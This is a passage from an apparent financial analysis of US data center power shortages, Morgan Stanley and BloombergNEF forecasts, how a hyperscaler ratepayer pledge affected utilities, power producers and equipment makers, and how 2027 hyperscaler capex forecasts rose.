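Forecasts that look contradictory often cover different places, years or equipment. According to Utility Dive, S&P expects US data center demand to exceed 180 gigawatts in 2030. That is over 60 gigawatts above BloombergNEF's project forecast. Morgan Stanley expects worldwide IT capacity, the power available to computing equipment excluding cooling, to be 136 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 316 in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). The forecast by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis covers a single year's growth.

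| Forecaster | Published | Region and date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | December 2025 | US, 2035 | 106 GW | Data center demand, from projects |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US, 2030 | 118 GW | Installed data centers, from projects |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US, 2035 | 194 GW | Installed data centers, from projects |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US, 2033 | 207 GW | Power for AI chips, with no other limits |
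| S&P | 2026 | US, 2030 | Over 180 GW | Data center demand |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | World, 2027 | About 50 GW | Data centers added in one year |
| Morgan Stanley | February 2026 | US, 2028 | 74 GW | Data center demand |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2026 | US, 2028 | 97 GW | Power that developers need |
| Morgan Stanley | November 2026 | World, 2030 | 316 GW | IT capacity |

Even estimates for the same country and year vary widely. BloombergNEF said that published forecasts of US capacity in 2030 differed by about 100 gigawatts, twice what the country had at the end of 2025. It placed its own forecast in the middle.

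Data centers also compete with other customers for power. Bank of America analysts suggested that the United States could need more than 230 gigawatts of new generating capacity over five years, while regulated utilities were likely to add only about 93. Data centers could add roughly 125 gigawatts of demand in that period.

### How Morgan Stanley calculates the shortage

In the June calculation that Waggs describes, Morgan Stanley estimates the shortage as the power that the chips will need minus the power that developers can expect to get.

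| Step | US data centers, 2026 to 2028 |
|---|---|
| Power that new data centers need | 67.6 GW |
| Less data centers under construction (75% of 19.8 GW) | 14.9 GW |
| Less spare capacity for grid connections | 15.0 GW |
| Shortage before faster sources of power | 37.7 GW |
| Less faster sources of power | 27 to 46 GW |

The faster sources avoid the usual wait for a grid connection. They include gas turbines and fuel cells at the data center, sites next to nuclear plants, and former Bitcoin mines, which already have power connections. The analysts gave nuclear sites a probability of 75% and each of the others 90%. Their middle estimate left a shortage of about 1 gigawatt, and their low estimate, which they thought more likely, left about 11. Lichtenberg also reported a 38-gigawatt shortage before counting the faster sources, which supports the newsletter's account.

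An error in the chip forecast produces a proportionally larger error in the estimated shortage. If the data centers needed 20% less power than the June calculation assumed, the shortage before counting faster sources of power would fall by more than a third, from 38 gigawatts to 24.

Morgan Stanley's best-known forecasts for 2028 are a 49-gigawatt shortage, made in February 2026, and a 32-gigawatt shortage, made in October. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the expected shortage shrank by a third or that companies kept the promise they made in March.

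Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026) projected demand of 74 gigawatts and a shortfall of 49, leaving 25 gigawatts available. That is close to what construction and spare grid connections supplied in the June calculation, so the February figure probably leaves out turbines, fuel cells and other faster sources. The October figure includes them, according to 卜's *大摩拆解：1.6万亿美元AI基建投资落空的三大推手*. Data centers would need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and would lack about a third of that even if companies used every faster source the bank counted.

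In October, the bank expected turbines and engines at data centers to supply about 19 gigawatts and Bloom Energy's fuel cells to supply 6, according to 李佳 in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*. Adding those 25 gigawatts back gives a shortage of at least 57 gigawatts before counting faster sources of power. *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025) gives the earliest estimate, from November 2025.

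| Date of estimate | Shortage before faster sources | Shortage after them |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 44 GW | About 13 GW |
| February 2026 | 49 GW | – |
| June 2026 | 38 GW | 1 to 11 GW |
| October 2026 | At least 57 GW | 32 GW |

On a like-for-like basis, Morgan Stanley's estimate of the shortage more than doubled between November 2025 and October 2026, from 13 gigawatts to 32. The main reason seems to be higher demand, which the bank put at about 68 gigawatts in June and 97 in October. The October figure would have been about 106 gigawatts if the bank hadn't also cut its estimate of the American share of the world's AI computing from 60% to 55%. The bank expects the shortage to reach about 72 gigawatts in 2029.

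Morgan Stanley's estimates of faster supply hardly changed after the pledge. In November 2025, the bank expected 15 to 20 gigawatts from gas turbines and 5 to 8 from Bloom's fuel cells. In October 2026, seven months after the pledge, it expected 19 and 6. The pledge had no visible effect on how much power the bank expected companies to generate on site by 2028. It may still have had an effect that these estimates don't show, because turbine makers' order books limit what anyone can install by then, and companies can also keep the pledge by paying for new plants on the grid.

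The idea of private supply also predates the pledge. Morgan Stanley's February article, published five days before the signing, described data centers that "bring their own power" as a trend.

### What on-site power can contribute

BloombergNEF says its main forecast can't be met without a large amount of on-site gas generation. It forecasts that U.S. data centers will grow from 47 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 194 in 2035, an increase of 147. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data center demand in a year. Ten years at that pace would provide 100 gigawatts and leave about 47 for on-site plants, close to the 48 gigawatts that BloombergNEF says companies must build.

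The result is sensitive to the pace of grid connections. Tom's Hardware gives the record as 7.1 gigawatts a year, not 10. At that pace, the grid would connect 71 gigawatts in ten years, and companies would need about 76 gigawatts from elsewhere.

Developers have announced 124 gigawatts of on-site gas plants, but BloombergNEF could match only 56% of that capacity to a planned opening date, and only a small share is under construction. Most of the projects haven't named an equipment supplier, according to Latitude Media, so some may not have ordered turbines.

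Building a private power system is also difficult. As of July 2026, only one large data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, ran without a grid connection, using gas turbines and batteries. Two other gas-powered sites, Colossus 1 and the Stargate campus in Abilene, had trouble reaching full performance after they switched on. Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus said too few workers had the electrical skills such systems require.

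Many developers see on-site gas as a stopgap until they are connected to the grid. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that the plants may keep running afterwards because that will be cheaper. A company that uses a temporary plant also pays twice, first for the plant and later for the grid connection that replaces it. The spending on the plant is capex if the company owns it.

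### Why new supply takes years

Transformers are among the slowest equipment to arrive. According to 龙, Morgan Stanley's Vishwanath Tirupattur put the average wait at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the larger kind that connects a power plant to the grid, up from 12 to 16 weeks before the pandemic. A company that ordered both on the day of the pledge would receive them in August and December 2028.

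Large turbines take even longer. Foley's *The Great Power Up* says that manufacturers such as GE Vernova have orders extending into 2028 to 2030. S&P Global expects the power shortage to be worst through 2028 and 2029, when new supply begins to catch up. In some regions, developers wait five to seven years for a grid connection.

Workers are scarce too. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimates that the United States will need more than 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople by 2030, and that the current workforce can install only about 10 to 20 gigawatts of gas plants a year. A company can outbid its rivals for electricians, but this raises construction costs without adding much to the national total.

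Getting local approval has also become a source of delay. In August, Morgan Stanley analysts told clients that "capital alone no longer clears a site" and that political opposition was now a risk to price into each project, like the cost of land or labor. They thought a nationwide ban was unlikely, but states and localities decide on zoning, permits, tax breaks and utility rates. The analysts also found that opposition grew disproportionately with a project's size, which is bad for hyperscalers because their largest planned campuses need a gigawatt or more.

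Some delays come from reviews rather than bans. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a grid connection. Morgan Stanley expected the audit to disrupt schedules but not destroy demand. In Wisconsin, regulators restarted the approval process for a power line to Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt Project Lighthouse. As a result, the site may not have full power until October 2028, or the spring of 2029 in a pessimistic case, according to 李佳, which could leave Oracle with installed servers it can't run.

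Both parties were proposing conditions on data centers before the November 2026 elections. In Ohio, where Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are building, the Democratic candidate for governor, Amy Acton, supported a conditional pause on new projects. Her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, wanted developers to pay full property taxes and give nearby residents free electricity. Across the states whose elections it was watching, Morgan Stanley counted nearly 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction, planned or with land already bought, including 24 gigawatts in Texas.

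On 3 November, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026).

The results are relevant to the pledge because Morgan Stanley had listed it among the industry's answers to local opposition. If the pledge had persuaded residents to accept data centers, it could have raised capex by keeping projects on schedule, even without new power plants. Eight months after the signing, it hadn't persuaded most voters in those places. Besides electricity bills, people object to noise, water use and the loss of farmland, and a company can pay its whole power bill without addressing any of these.

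### Whether a shortage raises or lowers capital spending

A company with idle AI servers has good reason to pay more for power. According to Waggs, a server uses about $10,000 of electricity a year and loses about $40,000 of its value, so a year without power wastes four times what the electricity would have cost. The Morgan Stanley workbook values each year of earlier access to power at about $4.44 billion per gigawatt, while a one-gigawatt gas plant costs about $2.5 billion. By this estimate, building the plant would be worthwhile even if it only opened the data center a year sooner.

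Paying for power in this way would still add little to capex. At $2,500 per kilowatt, the 25 gigawatts of turbines, engines and fuel cells that Morgan Stanley expects from 2026 to 2028 would cost about $63 billion, or $21 billion a year. If the four hyperscalers owned a quarter of the equipment, they would spend about $5 billion a year, or 3% of Munster's $166 billion gap.

The power shortage could also lead companies to spend more on chips. Replacing the older chips in existing data centers would add to hyperscalers' capex and depreciation, according to 卜's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, a summary of a column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant. At Bernstein's prices, new Vera Rubin racks for a 1-gigawatt data center would cost $26.8 billion. That is less than the $39.5 billion cost of building a new data center, so a company that replaced chips instead of building would spend less overall.

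If projects are delayed instead, the effect on spending can be much larger. A hyperscaler usually buys servers only months before a data center opens, because chips lose value quickly and are useless without power. A later opening therefore delays the purchase. Delaying one gigawatt of data center capacity can postpone as much spending as 16 gigawatts of new gas plants would add.

Some companies may buy the chips anyway and store them. Morgan Stanley warned that hyperscalers could do this for a while, which would support chip makers' sales, but that no company can keep buying equipment it can't turn on. AI companies already hold nearly $350 billion of assets that aren't yet in use, according to Bryant's column. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) reported that customers might eventually delay deliveries or cancel orders, and that suppliers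 of memory and optical parts would be among the most exposed.

Morgan Stanley estimated in November that about 5 gigawatts of US data centers due in 2028 would be delayed until 2029, and it expected the large cloud companies to broadly keep their spending plans, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity* (2026). The estimate came after worries about the elections had pushed AI shares down.

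The 5-gigawatt figure is far smaller than the 32-gigawatt shortage because it concerns when planned data centers will open, while the shortage concerns whether developers can get enough electricity. A data center can open late, open with only part of its power, or never be scheduled even though the chips for it exist.

At Bernstein's prices, the 5 gigawatts would cost nearly $200 billion, more than Munster's entire gap. But most of that spending would move from 2028 to 2029, because the companies wouldn't have bought the chips before 2028. The land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment for 5 gigawatts cost about $64 billion. If the companies had planned to spend half of that in 2027 and the delay pushed that half into later years, capex in 2027 would be $32 billion lower, and some of the reduction would be at companies outside Munster's four.

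Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that delays won't sharply reduce what opens in 2027, because most of the large sites they counted were already more than half built. SemiAnalysis has also argued that determined companies find ways to get power without relying on the grid. In its study of on-site generation, it reported that when xAI couldn't get power in Tennessee in time, the company built a gigawatt-scale power plant across the state line in Mississippi.

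Their reply is more convincing for 2027 than for later years. A half-built site has usually secured its main permits and ordered its transformers, so new local restrictions are unlikely to stop it. Many later projects are much more exposed to those restrictions. Half of the large data centers announced in 2026 hadn't begun construction by October, according to figures from the research firm Currence that Bryant cited. So SemiAnalysis could be right about 2027 and Morgan Stanley about 2028.

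Delays can also raise the growth rate that Munster was forecasting without increasing total spending. Suppose the four companies plan to spend $640 billion in 2026 and $730 billion in 2027, an increase of 14%. If late power pushes $20 billion of purchases from 2026 to 2027, they spend $620 billion and then $750 billion, an increase of 21%. The companies buy the same equipment, but the delay closes more than a quarter of the gap between the consensus and Munster's 40%.

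## Which energy companies investors expected to gain

Among energy companies, those that build new supply had the strongest share gains of 2026, while owners of existing power plants mostly lost value. Investors who believed that the pledge would raise hyperscalers' spending on energy had a reason to buy shares in the companies that would receive the money, but four prominent energy stocks fell in the week after the signing.

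### Regulated utilities

A regulated utility makes its profit on the power plants and lines it builds. A state commission lets it charge customers enough to cover its costs, plus a set return on the money its shareholders have invested in those assets. The value of the assets after depreciation is called the rate base.

In April 2026, Wisconsin regulators approved terms for WEC Energy, a Milwaukee utility that will supply data centers for Microsoft and Oracle. According to *The Tale of Two Grids* (Winter, 2026), a report by the investment firm Gabelli Funds, WEC may earn 10.48% to 10.98% a year on shareholders' money, which makes up 57% of its data center investment. On similar terms, a utility that built a $2.5 billion gas plant could at first earn about $149 million to $156 million a year for its shareholders.

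1. Shareholders provide 57% of the cost, or $1.425 billion, and the utility borrows the rest.
2. At an allowed return of 10.5%, the plant adds about $150 million to profit in its first year.
3. If the utility previously earned $1.5 billion on 300 million shares, its earnings rise from $5.00 to $5.50 a share, or 10%.
4. If it has to sell 7 million new shares to help pay for the plant, earnings reach only $5.37 a share, an increase of about 7%.

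The plant's value in the rate base then shrinks every year as the plant depreciates, so the utility has to keep building for its profit to keep growing.

The pledge could raise a utility's profit if it led technology companies to request more power plants and pay for them through their rates. It would raise profit much less if the companies paid for the equipment upfront. A utility generally earns no return on a substation its customer bought, because its shareholders invested nothing in it.

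Shares of Entergy, which serves Louisiana and three neighboring states, had risen nearly 150% since the beginning of 2024, according to a July S&P Global article (Good, 2026). Entergy expects its rate base to grow from $46 billion in 2025 to $97 billion in 2030. The midpoint of its 2030 earnings guidance is $7.20 a share, up from $3.91 in 2025, which is growth of 13% a year. Winter expected Entergy's March agreement to supply Meta's Hyperion data center, including seven gas plants, to add materially to earnings.

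The agreement came three weeks after the pledge, but more than a year earlier Fortune (2025) had described how Entergy would profit from building power plants for Meta in Louisiana. If Entergy owns the plants, an investor could profit from Meta's demand for power even though the construction cost would not be part of the capex Munster was forecasting.

NiSource, an Indiana utility company, will build power plants for hyperscalers through NIPSCO Generation, an affiliate of its regulated utility. The affiliate is "ring-fenced", meaning that its costs and debts stay separate from those of the utility that serves households.

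Suppose the $2.5 billion plant in the example depreciates by $125 million a year, its data center closes after five years, and nobody else wants the power. The remaining $1.875 billion of the plant's cost still has to be recovered. In the first year after the closure, the plant costs about $277 million before fuel and taxes: $112 million for shareholders, $40 million of interest at 5%, and $125 million of depreciation. If an ordinary utility with a million household customers owns the plant and regulators let it recover the whole cost, each household pays about $277 extra that year. If a ring-fenced affiliate owns the plant, households pay nothing. The affiliate collects whatever the technology company owes under its contract, and the affiliate's investors and lenders bear the rest.

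Andrew DeVries of the research firm CreditSights told Good that NiSource's share price included a premium for this protection. He expected that within a few years investors would focus more on "who really protects the ratepayers". If he is right, the principle behind the pledge could affect what utilities are worth even if the pledge itself changes little. NiSource's growth will also depend heavily on one customer, Amazon, whose demand is due to begin on 1 January 2027 and reach nearly 3 gigawatts by the end of 2032. Winter gives NiSource's target for annual earnings growth as 9–10% in one place and 8–9% in another.

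Regulators can take away much of a utility's gain. In June 2026, Pennsylvania's House unanimously passed a bill to cap utilities' returns at two percentage points above the yield on 10-year US government bonds. At the 4.4% yield of late June, the cap would have been 6.4%, and the example plant would have earned $91 million in its first year instead of $150 million. Winter reported that most observers didn't expect the state Senate to pass the bill. Local opposition is another risk. Developers canceled more than 20 data center projects, with 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, in the first quarter after public protests.

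Utilities were already promising fast growth when the companies signed the pledge. On 2 March, Barclays analysts wrote that utilities' earnings per share were growing "closer to 8% at the midpoint" (S&P Global, 2026). In June, Winter calculated that analysts expected average growth of 7.6% a year through 2028. The two figures may cover different companies, but they provide no evidence that the pledge raised expectations for the industry. In July, Vincent Sorgi, the chief executive of the utility PPL, welcomed the pledge as "consistent with our approach" (White House, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, 2026). He said PPL had moved early to make large customers pay their share.

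### Independent power producers

Companies such as Constellation Energy, Vistra and NRG have no guaranteed return on most of their plants. They sell electricity at market prices or under contracts. A producer with a 1-gigawatt plant might sell 8 million megawatt-hours a year. If a shortage raises the price by $10 per megawatt-hour, the producer earns an extra $80 million a year without building anything. If new plants later push the price back down, it loses that extra income.

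The pledge could therefore hurt these companies. It asks for "new or otherwise additive" supply, and much of their existing output would not qualify. They would gain if they built or expanded plants for technology companies, but lose if other firms built enough capacity to lower prices.

Investors first treated a similar policy as good news. In January, Trump and several governors urged PJM to hold an auction in which technology companies would bid for 15-year power contracts. Vistra's shares rose nearly 3% before the market opened, and Constellation's and Talen's rose nearly 2%, according to Asianet Newsable's *VST, CEG, TLN Stocks Rise Pre-Market On Trump-Backed Push*.

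By August, investors were more worried about new competition. Dow Jones' *Red-Hot Power Stocks are Losing Steam* attributed the change to new policies in Texas and the PJM region. PJM's latest auction had left it 6.8 gigawatts short of the supply it wanted for the year starting in mid-2028. It planned to offer payments for up to 15 years to additional sources of power. It also proposed that, from June 2027, large data centers without their own new supply could lose power when the grid was under stress. Analysts expected the changes to lower future capacity prices. Hugh Wynne of the research firm SSR said existing generators had been "perfectly happy not to build anything" while those prices kept rising.

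The proposed PJM rule would give data centers a stronger reason to bring new power than the pledge does, because a company that ignored the rule could lose electricity. Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, replied that early data center construction would have to rely on existing plants, since new ones take too long. James West of Melius Research added that producers could expand existing plants more cheaply than others could build new ones. Both points are reasonable, given the wait for turbines, but they depend on producers signing contracts with data centers. Good reported that after Talen's 2024 deal with Amazon, analysts had expected independent producers to win most of the hyperscalers' business, but Paul Zimbardo of the investment bank Jefferies said the opposite had happened.

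### Turbines and electrical equipment

Equipment makers can profit whether a utility, an independent producer or a hyperscaler builds a power plant. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, also sells transformers and other grid equipment. Its orders rose quickly before and after the pledge. The growth rates below exclude acquisitions.

| Quarter | GE Vernova's orders | Growth from a year earlier |
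|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $14.6 billion | 55% |
| October–December 2025 | $22.2 billion | 65% |
| January–March 2026 | $18.3 billion | 71% |
| April–June 2026 | $24.2 billion | 88% |
| July–September 2026 | $29.3 billion | 96% |

The last row comes from FinanzNachrichten's *GE Vernova* (2026). Growth was already accelerating in the final quarter of 2025, when the company GE Vernova recorded more orders than in the quarter of the signing (*GE Vernova*, 2026). Its first-quarter results cover less than four weeks after the pledge.

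Gas turbines provide a closer test, because the pledge specifically calls for new power plants. GE Vernova counts firm orders together with slot reservations, which are payments that hold a place in its production schedule. GE Vernova (2025) reported a combined total of 62 gigawatts at the end of September 2025. The company later reported 100 gigawatts at the end of March 2026 and 116 at the end of June. The total grew by an average of 19 gigawatts a quarter over the six months to March, which were nearly over when the companies signed the pledge, and by 16 gigawatts in the first full quarter afterwards, so the pledge didn't produce a visible surge.

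However, GE Vernova may have had little left to sell. By July it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A manufacturer with full factories can raise prices when demand grows, but it will record much of the revenue only when it delivers the turbines.

Only some of these orders come directly from hyperscalers. In October 2025, they accounted for about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations and had ordered roughly $900 million of electrical equipment that year, according to Particle News. The one-third figure covers only reservations, so it doesn't measure the hyperscalers' share of the whole backlog.

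Other customers order turbines on the hyperscalers' behalf. Chevron will use GE Vernova's equipment in the West Texas gas complex that will supply Microsoft. American Electric Power, a utility with many data center customers, has secured more than 10 gigawatts of gas turbines from major manufacturers, though some of these will presumably also serve factories and homes. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) named data centers as the main source of GE Vernova's growth after its total backlog reached $197 billion in the third quarter. But Scott Strazik, the company's chief executive, had described an increasingly diverse customer base in July.

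### Fast on-site power

Bloom Energy has the clearest orders from a company that signed the pledge, Oracle. Its fuel cells can supply a data center that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. Bloom's shares rose 14% on 14 April after Oracle expanded their partnership to as much as 2.8 gigawatts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy Jumps 14%, Oracle Rises 7%* (2026). Barchart (2026) reported that the shares rose more than 20% two weeks later, when investors learned that Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico would use up to 2.45 gigawatts of Bloom's fuel cells. The 2.8 gigawatts may include this project, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

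Both figures are also maximums, so Oracle could buy less. The deals do not show that the pledge caused the spending, because Oracle was already a customer and needed power quickly. Bloom's chief executive, KR Sridhar, said on an earnings call that bringing their own power had become "a business necessity" for hyperscalers.

Oracle's business is also a risk for Bloom. On 6 March, Bloom's shares fell 15.5% after the report that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped their expansion in Abilene. According to Parameter (2026), the shares then cost about 119 times expected annual earnings per share, against about 18 for the industry. Investors who pay that much expect years of rapid growth, and one canceled project can change their minds.

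### Share prices around the signing

Shares in NextEra Energy, a large utility and power developer, fell 1.6% on 5 March, the day after the signing, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 0.6%, according to Zacks Equity Research's *NextEra Energy (NEE) Dips More Than Broader Market* (2026). Shares in GE Vernova fell 3.1% to $815, according to Trendlyne's *GE Vernova LLC Splits, Dividends and Corporate Actions*.

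Constellation's shares fell 5.2% to $300.69 about a week after the signing, on a day when the S&P 500 lost only 0.1% (Yahoo! Finance, *Constellation Energy Corporation (CEG) Registers a Bigger Fall Than the Market*). They had traded at $330 on 2 March. Parsh (2026), in *Constellation Energy Corporation (CEG)*, thought they were worth only $205, so they were vulnerable to any bad news.

These falls don't show that investors thought the pledge was bad for energy companies. Trump had announced the pledge eight days before the signing, so the signing contained little new information. Suppose investors thought the pledge would make a utility 2% more valuable, and were 90% sure after Trump's speech that the companies would sign. Its shares would have risen 1.8% after the speech and only 0.2% after the signing. A 0.2% rise would be hard to see in NextEra's 1.6% fall the day after the signing.

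The days after the speech are also hard to interpret because the war with Iran began on 28 February, between the speech and the signing. Utility shares had risen 12% in 2026 to a record high in late February, then lost nearly 10% as the war raised oil prices and fears of inflation, according to Winter. The yield on 10-year US government bonds rose from 4.18% at the end of 2025 to above 4.5% during the first half of 2026. Higher yields hurt utilities because they make safe bonds more attractive relative to utility dividends and raise the cost of the heavy borrowing that utilities use to build.

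The differences between companies are much larger over a longer period. The table shows how far each company's shares had moved since the start of 2026, with June figures from Winter and August figures from Dow Jones.

| Company | Main business | To 25 June | To 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entergy | Regulated utility | +26% | – |
| NiSource | Regulated utility | +16% | – |
| Constellation | Power producer | −24% | −21% |
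| Vistra | Power producer | +4% | −10% |
| NRG | Power producer | −7% | −25% |
| GE Vernova | Turbines and grid equipment | – | +55% |
| Caterpillar | Engines and turbines | – | +47% |
| S&P 500 | Market index | +8% | – |

The pattern fits a policy that favors new supply over existing plants, but the pledge was only one of several such policies and had the least legal force. The figures also include two months before the signing. Bloom's gains came mostly after it, and its shares doubled in the two months to 1 June, according to Bloomberg's *Bloom CEO Has No Plans to Sell Shares After AI Investor Run-up* (2026). Oracle's orders are a better explanation for that rise than a promise Oracle made in March without naming an amount.

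### The risk of building too much

Companies that build for a boom can lose heavily if demand doesn't arrive. DeVries told Good that more than a dozen utilities entered the unregulated power business around 2000. Many plants of that period depended on market prices, which fall when too many plants open at once, while each plant's debt stays the same. DeVries recalled "numerous bankruptcies" and companies that gave their plants to creditors. By June 2026, GE Vernova alone had orders and reservations well above the 66 gigawatts of turbines that all buyers ordered in 2000, although it will deliver them over several years.

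Supporters of the current expansion can reply that take-or-pay contracts move this risk to the technology companies. A utility with such a contract is much safer than a producer in 2000 that had to sell at the market price.

The protection lasts only as long as the contract and depends on the customer's ability to pay. PPL's new terms for data centers in Pennsylvania require at least a 10-year commitment. If a $2.5 billion plant loses value evenly over 20 years, half its cost, or $1.25 billion, is still unrecovered when a 10-year contract ends. The owner then needs a renewal, another buyer or a good market price. Amazon or Microsoft could probably pay for an idle plant, but a younger AI company that missed its revenue targets might not be able to.

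Who bears the risk of a plant without a contract also depends on who owns it. Hot Air's *Utilities Efforts Would Undermine President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), an opinion article, argued that if utilities such as Exelon returned to building power plants, they would shift the risk onto customers who can't choose another supplier. An independent producer that builds too much loses its shareholders' money, but a regulated utility may be able to recover the loss from households if its state commission agrees, which the pledge was meant to prevent.

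Take-or-pay contracts for electricity don't directly protect equipment makers. If orders fall after 2030, GE Vernova could have more factory space than it needs, even if every existing power plant has a paying customer. Bloom may be less exposed, since Sridhar told Bloomberg that sales could repay the cost of a new factory in six months. Its shareholders could still lose most of their gains if sales then stopped growing.

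## How estimates for 2027 changed, and why

When Munster made his forecast in March 2026, analysts expected the four hyperscalers to spend about $730 billion in 2027. By early November they expected $1.04 trillion, more than the $896 billion his forecast implied. The forecasters who explained their increases mostly cited the price and supply of computing equipment.

### Company guidance during 2026

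The four companies raised their plans for 2026 by about $90 billion between January and October. Fitzgerald collected their guidance, in billions of dollars.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

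Much of the increase came soon after the pledge, which seems to support Munster, but part of it may only show that the January estimate for Microsoft was too low. The top of the combined range rose from about $660 billion in January to $725 billion at the end of April, eight weeks after the signing. Microsoft accounted for $50 billion of that $65 billion increase. Its January figure was Fitzgerald's estimate, and TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the company's outlook at $190 billion after its April results.

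TrendForce, a chip and memory research firm, attributed roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion in planned capital spending to rising component costs. By July, Microsoft's figure for 2026 was $175 billion. Microsoft may have cut its plans, or the $190 billion figure from April may have been for its financial year.

Amazon and Google made their largest increases later. By July, Amazon had added $20 billion to its January plan, and Google had added $15 billion to the range it gave in April.

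The companies have described their 2027 spending without giving figures. Amazon said in October that it would spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald, summarizing the companies' early guidance, also reported that spending would "accelerate". He thought a combined trillion dollars in 2027 seemed likely.

Spending at the end of 2026 gives a better idea of what to expect in 2027. To meet their October guidance, Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected her company to spend more than $50 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Using the midpoints for Alphabet and Meta and $50 billion for Microsoft, the three companies would spend about $172 billion.

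If the companies spent as much in every quarter of 2027 as they planned to spend in the last quarter of 2026, their 2027 total would be $689 billion, 35% more than the $510 billion they planned for 2026. They could therefore come close to Munster's 40% without raising quarterly spending any further. The calculation leaves out Amazon because Fitzgerald's quarterly figures for it include finance leases, while its $220 billion guidance covers only cash spending.

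### The new consensus for 2027

The $1.04 trillion figure comes from a 5 November note by the investment bank Jefferies, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). It is the consensus estimate of 2027 capital spending for the same four companies as Munster's forecast. It implies growth of 41% to 44% from the $720 billion to $740 billion they planned for 2026.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
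|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, early March | $640 billion | $730 billion | 14% |
| Munster, 4 March | $640 billion | $896 billion | 40% |
| Consensus, June | About $750 billion | About $920 billion | 22% |
| Consensus, 5 November | $720–740 billion | $1,040 billion | 41–44% |

The June row uses the Goldman Sachs note and may cover a slightly different list of companies.

Analysts had come round to Munster's percentage within eight months, and from a higher base.

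The consensus for 2027 rose by $310 billion. About a third of that increase reflects spending that companies had already planned for 2026. If analysts had kept their 14% growth rate and only updated the 2026 starting point to $730 billion, their forecast would have risen by $102 billion, to $832 billion. The other $208 billion came from expecting faster growth in 2027.

Munster was right that analysts would have to raise their forecasts, and his percentage was close to where they ended up. It won't be clear whether he was right about spending until the companies report their 2027 results. The consensus of $1.04 trillion could also be wrong, and it could now be too high rather than too low.

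Analysts still expect spending to level off soon, now after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each year to 2030. Analysts seem to be repeating the error that made the March forecast too low, with the slowdown expected a year later. But they could be right this time, because each further 40% increase would add more than $400 billion to annual spending.

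### Why published totals differ

Forecasts for 2027 range from about $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, mostly because they cover different companies.

| Forecaster | Date | Companies | Capex in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, from Jefferies | November | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $1.04 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | July | The same four and SpaceX | About $1.2 trillion |
| TrendForce | October | The same four, Oracle and four Chinese companies | More than $1.5 trillion |

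The Morgan Stanley figure comes from 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍*, and the TrendForce figure from 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026). The four Chinese companies are ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce's $1.5 trillion covers nine companies, five of which are not in Munster's $896 billion forecast, so the gap between the two figures doesn't by itself show that Munster was far too cautious.

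The list of companies counted can also change between forecasts. In February, a week before the pledge, TrendForce's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) counted eight companies. By May the firm had added ByteDance and forecast $830 billion. Some of that $120 billion increase is ByteDance's spending. The growth rates are safer to compare. TrendForce's forecast of 2026 growth rose from 61% in February to 79% in May and 106% in October.

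Estimates also differ in how they treat leases. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion in finance leases and $35.8 billion in cash paid for property and equipment (the figures are rounded and can overlap slightly). A forecaster who counted only cash would put Microsoft's spending about 13% lower.

The effect could grow as more leases begin. As of February, the five largest hyperscalers had promised $662 billion for data center leases that hadn't yet begun, up from $152 billion at the end of 2023, according to the rating agency Moody's (cited in 龙, *Jefferies警告“2008时刻*).

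### What forecasters said caused the increases

TrendForce gave the most specific explanation. On 14 October, it raised its forecast of 2027 growth for the nine companies from 50% to 60%, which is worth about $96 billion on its 2026 total of $957 billion. 金融界 lists three reasons:

- TrendForce expected complete servers to become more expensive.
- Shortages of parts had led suppliers to raise their prices.
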